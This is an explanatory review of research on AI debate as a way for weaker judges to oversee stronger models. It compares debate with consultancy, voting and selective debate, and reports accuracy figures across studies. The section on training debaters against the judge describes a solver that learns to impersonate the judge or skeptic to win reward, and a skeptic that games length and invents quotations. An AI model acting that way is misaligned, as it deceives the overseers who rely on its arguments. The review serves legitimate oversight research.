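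Stopping too soon also caused errors. In debates between people, a quarter of the wrong verdicts involved a judge who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Another 8 percent involved a judge who stopped right after switching sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations, much like Shrivastava's patience window.

The most encouraging result for Irving's conjecture is that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate because the extra skill helped the honest side more. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025)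 suggests one possible reason for the honest side's advantage. This tendency would help a judge when the models' beliefs are true, but not when both debaters believe the same falsehood.

### How much of the gain comes from arguing?

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50 percent of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) notes that Khan's GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time. Much of debate's 22-point lead with model judges may therefore come from the judge's tendency to believe the consultant when it sees only one side. The baseline is still fairly realistic because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is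 in much the same position.

Arnesen and colleagues separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of hearing them argue with each other. They used the same kind of story questions and trained the judge to be less trusting.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
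| Two debaters who reply to each other | 77% |

Showing the judge a case for each answer accounted for 7 points of the 9-point difference between one consultant and a debate. The other 2 points include any effect of the debaters' replies and of training them to debate instead of consult. Debates with one turn per debater, which allow no replies, were also as accurate as debates with two.

Training the debaters helped somewhat. Arnesen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debate copies of itself and rewarded it for convincing the judge. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points, although nobody told the debaters which answers were right. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story. Consultants given similar training quoted less and repeated themselves more, and they didn't make the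 judge any more accurate.

All these experiments give the debaters a text that the judge can't see, so some of debate's benefit comes from the debaters quoting it to the judge. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues, extended the tests to maths, coding and logic, where the judge can see the whole problem. Later papers summarise its results as mixed. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and it didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

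### When the judge can see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model proposes a solution to a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle. A skeptic running on the same model says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Neither side has to defend a position it considers false. In the baseline, the proposer defends its own solution without a skeptic.

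The last column gives the change in macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
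| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

A simpler prompt for the judge improved the baseline, which reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. The two changes close to zero could be due to chance.

Debate helped when the skeptic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the skeptic's objections instead of summarising them. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the skeptic was no better than the judge, and its presence seemed to make the judge do less of its own reasoning. gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a skeptic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

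A strong debater and a weak judge are therefore not enough. All the debaters could solve more problems than their judges, but only some were better at spotting wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they have only five pairs and derived it from the same data. A developer can still test both conditions on just a few hundred solutions with known verdicts before building a debate.

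In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the skeptic's. A developer who trusts the skeptic could get almost the same accuracy by asking it directly. The judge is meant for cases where the skeptic might mislead, but this experiment included no incentive for the skeptic to do so.

Letting the debaters reply to each other made no measurable difference. For these three pairs, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases whether or not it read the replies. On tasks like these, a developer could reasonably end the debate after the skeptic's first objection.

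### When debaters train against the judge

Training can reward debaters for misleading the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve hard maths problems, using verdicts from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The judge read only the solution in the baseline, but in the debate version it also read an objection from a skeptic whose reward was higher when the solver's was lower.

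Without a skeptic, the solver learned to fool the judge. About 30 percent of the way through training, roughly 90 percent of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or the absent skeptic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a skeptic, the judge's verdicts stayed much closer to the truth, and the solver's accuracy held up for many more training steps.

The best accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Preventing accuracy from collapsing probably matters more than the 2-point gain, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

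The skeptic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting objections to 150 words, and they expect debate training to produce such tricks unless something restrains the players. In one prompt, they told the skeptic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode that instruction.

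They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The skeptic began to invent quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the reply had brought no benefit, as in Elasky's experiments. An extra round may therefore be worth adding mainly when the judge is too weak to check an objection itself.

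### Judges who start out wrong

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may not be able to change the judge's mind. Two later studies test this by recording the judge's opinion before the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims after three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources and had to answer the judge's questions. The paper concludes that debate helps people assess such claims, although GPT-4o is now an old model.

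*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested debates between Claude Opus 4.5 debaters about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half of the human judges held a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Debate raised the judges' accuracy on more specific questions from 41.3 to 57.6 percent.

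That is a real improvement, but 57.6 percent isn't far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. Since the judges began below 50 percent, a debate that only made them doubt their false beliefs and guess would also have raised their accuracy. More confident judges were right more often. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the debates together, accuracy was 61.3 percent overall and 75.0 percent among those who were at least 85 percent confident.

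The same debates had mixed effects on model judges:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are too large to attribute to chance. Most of the models were already right on most questions before the debate, so they had less to gain and more to lose than people did. Even after the debate, people were much less accurate than every model except Gemma, although the paper's title makes the results sound like a victory for human judges.

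The researchers also wrote beliefs into the judges' prompts, true for half of the judges and false for the other half, which put overall accuracy near 50 percent before the debate. After the debate, accuracy rose from 50.3 to 60.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8 to 60.9 percent for GPT-4o, but fell from 52.3 to 50.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro judges given a false belief, accuracy rose from 3.5 to only 20.2 percent. This may be weak evidence of real stubbornness, because a model told to believe something may be following its instructions when it refuses to change its mind.

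Several human judges did better than one. Their majority verdict was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Discussing the debate afterwards did not make them more accurate. Panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse after a discussion, while seven-member panels that mixed different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

### Can confidence expose a bad argument?

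A judge might also look at how confident a model was when it wrote its argument. Language models assign a probability to every token they write, and low probabilities could signal weak reasoning. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confident Liar*, using debates about student essays. A GPT-4o-mini proposer argued for a range of scores, and a GPT-4o-mini skeptic looked for weaknesses in the essay. GPT-5-mini then read each argument and flagged serious failures, such as invented evidence or contradictions.

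Low confidence was a better sign of these failures in the proposer's arguments than in the skeptic's, with scores of 0.804 and 0.634. The score is the chance that a failed argument has lower confidence than a sound one, so guessing would give 0.5. Confidence also correlated more strongly with the general quality of the reasoning for the proposer (0.335 on average) than for the skeptic (0.177).

The skeptic wrote with lower confidence through most of its argument. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a critic has many possible objections to choose from, while a proposer's argument is more predictable. If that is right, a skeptic's unlikely choice of words may only mean that it could have raised a different objection. A judge who discounted uncertain arguments would then dismiss some good objections.

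These scores are probably too high because the researchers tried many ways of measuring confidence, such as using only the first or last part of an argument, and reported the best result for each role. They also relied on one model to decide what counted as a failure. The results so far cover only essays, where even a sound argument can't be checked against a correct answer as a factual claim can. The researchers plan to test maths and factual questions.

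## Which claims and which teams of models gain from debate?

An average over many questions can hide the cases in which debate helps. *More Debate, Same Evidence* tests debate on deciding whether a given piece of evidence supports a claim, and breaks the results down by type of claim. Three GPT-5.5 Chat debaters (a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert) judged 1,950 claims separately, read each other's arguments and judged again, using six calls per claim. The paper compared them with a single GPT-5 mini judge.

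| Claims | Number | GPT-5 mini | Panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (Wikipedia, subtle edits) | 250 | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 |
| Composed (four claims joined into one) | 200 | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 |
| RAGTruth (text written from documents) | 500 | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | 250 | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia, detailed evidence) | 500 | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 |
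| SciFact (scientific claims) | 250 | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 |

Only the differences on VitaminC, Composed and SciFact are too large to attribute to chance, and the one on Composed means little. Half of the claims in each dataset are supported, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50 percent. The panel came close to rejecting everything on Composed, where it accepted only 3.8 percent of the supported claims and GPT-5 mini accepted 0.2 percent.

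The panel also ran on a different model from the single judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a panel. When a stronger reasoning model served as the single judge, the 8.5-point gain on VitaminC became a loss of 1.3 points. That model scored 90.9 percent, 5.6 points above the panel's score in the table, so the panel's results apparently changed too. A single GPT-5.5 Chat judge would have been the right comparison, and the paper acknowledges that it lacks one.

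### A shifted threshold

According to the paper, the panel differed from a single judge mainly in how readily it accepted claims. On VitaminC, it accepted 76.4 percent of the supported claims, compared with 58.4 percent for GPT-5 mini, and rejected unsupported ones about as often. On RAGTruth, the panel was stricter, rejecting 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported claims and accepting 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones. Such a shift helps when the single judge is too strict or too lenient. It can't fully explain the results on SciFact, where the panel did worse on both kinds of claim.

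The second round added little new material. The median embedding distance between a second-round argument and the first-round discussion was only 0.068. Still, hiding the earlier discussion from the debaters lowered accuracy on WiCE from 83.6 to 78.8 percent, so reading it may have helped.

Rewriting the prompts didn't solve the problem. The original prompts got 64 of 120 test claims right, and the best of seven alternatives got 71. The original panel had abstained on all seven of the extra claims. No set of prompts got the other 49 right, so combining the alternatives wouldn't have helped. Forty of those 49 were supported claims that the panel rejected.

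The three roles also made many of the same mistakes. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's was 0.86, where 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same claims. The skeptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's, at 0.52, but the advocate and the expert could still outvote the skeptic.

### What a mixed team adds

Suppose two models each judge 75 of 100 claims correctly. If they fail on the same 25, neither starts with the right answer on a claim the other gets wrong. If they fail on partly different claims, they might both be right on 60, disagree on 30 with one of them right, and both be wrong on 10. A debate that always picked the right side would then get 90 claims right, while one that picked sides at random would get about 75. Mixing models therefore makes improvement possible, but only if the debate picks the right side more often than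 chance.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods with same-model teams against a single step-by-step call, across four models and nine question sets. No method beat the single call in more than a fifth of its 36 comparisons. They then tested mixed teams by picking either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B at random each time a debater spoke.

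| Method | Average over nine question sets |
|---|---|
| Panel of GPT-4o-mini | 74.3% |
| Panel of Llama-3.1-70B | 69.9% |
| Mixed panel | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, single step-by-step call | 77.0% |

The mixed panel beat both same-model panels on four of the nine sets and beat their average by 4.6 points. Most of the gain came from questions that only one of the two same-model panels could solve, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

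Zhang and colleagues compare the mixed panel with the average of the two models' single calls, which is 72.5 percent. But a developer with access to both models could use the better one, GPT-4o-mini, which alone did about as well as the mixed panel with one call instead of six. This comparison slightly disadvantages debate, because the panel's prompts didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the panels improved when they did.

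*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage in mixing models. Replacing its pair of different models with copies of one model lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam from 86.3 to 82.8 percent. Neither result shows that a mixed team needs to debate to benefit. In the study of 23 small models, the same mixed teams did slightly better when they voted than when they debated.

### Strong members and wrong majorities

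A mixed team also needs members who can recognise a good argument. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied this with logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The debaters had to work out each player's role from the players' statements. The debaters discussed one player at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion.

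Accuracy rose from 17.3 to 69.3 percent on puzzles with four players and from 3.3 to 36.0 percent on puzzles with eight. These are among the largest gains reported for debate, but the experiment doesn't show how much arguing contributed to them. The procedure also made the models reconsider each player separately, which a single model could do, and let a stronger model break ties at the end. The experiment had no single-model control with the same procedure and number of calls.

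The strength of a team's members mattered most, and a team of three weak models gained almost nothing from changes to the order or length of the debate. A team of three different strong models (GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did slightly better than three copies of GPT-5-nano. Wu and colleagues credit diversity, but GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash may simply have been better at the puzzles than GPT-5-nano. Adding a fourth debater also helped, but it was always the strongest model available.

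Weak debaters that started in a wrong majority rarely ended with the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 34.4 percent of the time, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6 percent of the time. A weak model may therefore give the team a different first answer but help little in deciding between answers.

With other factors held constant, final role accuracy was about 8.5 percentage points higher in debates that began without a clear majority than in those that began with one. A second full pass through the players made no clear difference.

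### Is the right answer among the first proposals?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give a way to measure how much a debate could gain over a vote. They call a question "recoverable" if at least one debater's first answer is right but the majority's is wrong. The gain from debate is then

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of questions that are recoverable, and R is the fraction of those that the debate gets right. N is the share of questions on which no model starts with the right answer, and I is the fraction of those that the debate gets right. V is the share of questions on which the first vote is right, and L is the fraction of those that the debate gets wrong.

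In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 exam questions. Their first vote was right on 217. The vote was wrong on another 35 even though at least one copy had the right answer, and no copy had the right answer to the other 48. After five rounds of debate and a final ruling, the team was right on 229, a gain of 12. For example, debate would produce that gain if it corrected 20 of the 35, solved two of the 48 and lost ten of the 217. Even a small L can remove much of the gain because it applies to every question the first vote got right.

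Long debates can also lose correct answers. At the start, at least one model on the team had the right answer to 84.0 percent of the questions. By the fifth round, that had fallen to 76.3 percent, the same as the accuracy of a vote, so even a better judge choosing among the team's answers could not have beaten the vote.

Debate can lower a team's accuracy even when some questions are recoverable. With OLMo-3-7B on a set of maths problems, debate lowered accuracy for all four teams, although 3.3 to 6.3 percent of the questions were recoverable, depending on the team.

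Zhao and colleagues also tested whether debaters respond to the content of arguments. They removed the answers from a correct argument and an incorrect one, matched their lengths, and gave each to a debater. In all four combinations of model and question set, the correct argument left the debater more favorable to the right answer. Choi and colleagues' theorem assumes that only the answers matter, and this result is evidence against that assumption, at least for these two small models.

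Debate also beat voting in their main comparison. With Qwen3-4B, an ordinary debate averaged 74.8 percent over eight question sets, while a vote over 20 answers averaged 71.6. Most of this lead comes from a set of 60 questions about moral scenarios, where debate scored 50.0 percent and voting scored 30.0. Without that set, the averages are 78.3 and 77.5. With OLMo-3-7B, debate led by 1.9 points.

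### Deciding beforehand whether to debate

If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could try to choose which ones to debate. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) measured how much a perfect choice would improve accuracy. On medical exam questions, a single model call was right 76.6 percent of the time. Debating every question corrected 11.9 percent of all answers but turned 6.6 percent from right to wrong, which brought accuracy to 81.9 percent. Debating only the questions that debate would correct, about one in eight, would have brought it to 88.5 percent.

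A real system has to predict which questions need debate. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's confidence, measured as the average probability it gave to the tokens in its first answer. If confidence is above a threshold, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, two more debaters answer, and all three revise their answers after reading the others.

On 229 yes-or-no questions, this system scored 71.2 percent with Llama-3.1-8B and used 2.5 calls per question. Debating every question took six calls per question and scored 70.7 percent, the same as a single call. Skipping debates therefore saved more than half the calls, but the system answered only one more question correctly.

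The larger gain with Llama-3.3-70B is weak evidence for debate. Accuracy rose from 80.4 to 82.5 percent, a gain of five questions, with an average of 1.07 calls per question. Each debate adds five calls, so there were at most three debates. At least two of the five extra correct answers must have come from something else, such as differences in the first answers.

Choosing the threshold is another problem. Fan and colleagues object that Eo and colleagues set theirs using labelled questions from the test data, which a system in real use wouldn't have. They also found that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

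*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, selective debate improves on both always debating and always voting. One condition is that first answers never become more accurate as measured uncertainty rises. The confidence stated by the GPT-5.5 Chat debaters in *More Debate, Same Evidence* did not meet this condition. They were right 62.9 percent of the time when their confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7, but only about 58 percent when it was 0.9 or higher.

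Fan and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on 41 features of the first answer, such as hedging words. The model first had to argue against its own answer, which gave the classifier more signs of hesitation to look for. They report using up to 92 percent fewer tokens. But the training labels recorded only whether the first answer was right, so the classifier couldn't learn directly from them which wrong answers a debate would fix.

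### Safe to debate, or useful to debate?

Disagreement between first answers is a simpler signal that doesn't depend on how confident a model sounds. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* tests it by asking Llama-3.1-8B each of 300 multi-step questions three times, then comparing a vote over the three answers with a separate debate.

| First three answers | Questions | Vote was right | Debate fixed | Debate spoiled |
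|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differed, debate did little harm and had a net gain of 14 questions. In the other two groups, where at least two answers agreed, it spoiled slightly more answers than it fixed. But 31 of the 47 answers that debate fixed were in those groups, including 17 where the first answers were unanimous. A rule that starts debate only when answers disagree would miss those 17, and it can't distinguish them from the answers that debate would spoil.

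The table also suggests why debate is safe when the first answers differ. Debate fixed between 25 and 28 percent of the vote's wrong answers in every group, so disagreement didn't make it much better at correcting errors. The groups differed mainly in how often the vote was wrong. The vote was wrong on 84 percent of the questions with three different answers, so there were few right answers that debate could turn into wrong ones.

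Debating only when all three answers differed scored 45.0 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for always debating and 40.3 percent for always voting. With Ministral 3 8B, the same rule scored 50.7 percent, compared with 49.0 percent for always voting. Neither lead over the best fixed method is statistically significant. Both are also small compared with the possible gain, since a perfect choice between voting and debate would have scored 56.0 percent in the first case and 58.0 percent with Ministral.

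The study then tried to find the unanimous errors by asking Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong and to say whether it would change the answer. Llama changed its answer in all 127 cases, including the 66 where it had been right. The prompt's wording may have caused this, but a system can't use a check that always gives the same result to decide when to debate.

### A budget for 1,000 claims

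A fact-checking team with 1,000 claims could run the loop of proposer, skeptic and judge on every claim, or it could first ask two different models for a verdict and debate only the claims on which the models disagree. Chen and colleagues' collaborative system used a similar shortcut.

In the earlier example, with a 500-token question and 300-token turns, a three-round debate used 15,300 tokens in nine calls, counting tokens read and written. At the same lengths, two first verdicts use 1,600 tokens in two calls.

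How often the two models differ depends on the claims. Liu and colleagues measured how often Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B differ on MMLU. Their system accepts an answer if both models give it independently. If the models differ, they debate. If they keep swapping answers or repeating the same disagreement, additional agents vote.

| How the system settled the question | Share | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
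|---|---|---|---|
| First answers agreed | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| Debate | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| Vote by additional agents | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |

At the same rate of agreement, the team would debate 199 of its 1,000 claims:

| Plan | Debates | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate every claim | 1,000 | 9,000 | 15.3 million |
| Debate only where two first verdicts differ | 199 | 3,791 | 4.6 million |

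The second plan saves about 70 percent of the tokens. It would use fewer tokens than debating every claim as long as the first verdicts differed on fewer than about 90 percent of the claims. If the judge ended every debate after one round, each debate would use only 3,300 tokens. The saving would then fall to about 32 percent, and the 90 percent limit would fall to about 52 percent.

Skipping debate on claims where the two models agree leaves their shared errors uncorrected. At these rates, the models would agree on the wrong verdict for about 63 of the 1,000 claims, which is nearly half of the roughly 137 errors left at the end.

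Debating the agreed claims as well probably wouldn't fix many of those errors. When Liu and colleagues removed the early stop, accuracy rose only from 86.30 to 86.36 percent, while token use doubled. The debates on disputed questions seemed useful on MMLU, where skipping straight to the vote lowered accuracy to 83.6 percent. Skipping the debates made almost no difference on GPQA's harder science questions.

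Shared errors could be more common for claims than for these exam questions. Two models that are both wrong on a four-option question may pick different options, which triggers a debate. If the only verdicts are "supported" and "refuted", two models that are both wrong always agree. The team should therefore measure the error rate among agreed verdicts before deciding to skip debate on them.

Debating only the disputed claims saves 10.7 million tokens, which might be better used to gather evidence on the 801 agreed ones. That is about 13,300 tokens per agreed claim, enough to search for and read several more documents. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that letting debaters retrieve documents cut their failure rate on multi-step factual questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Increasing the number of debaters from three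 to seven didn't significantly reduce failures.
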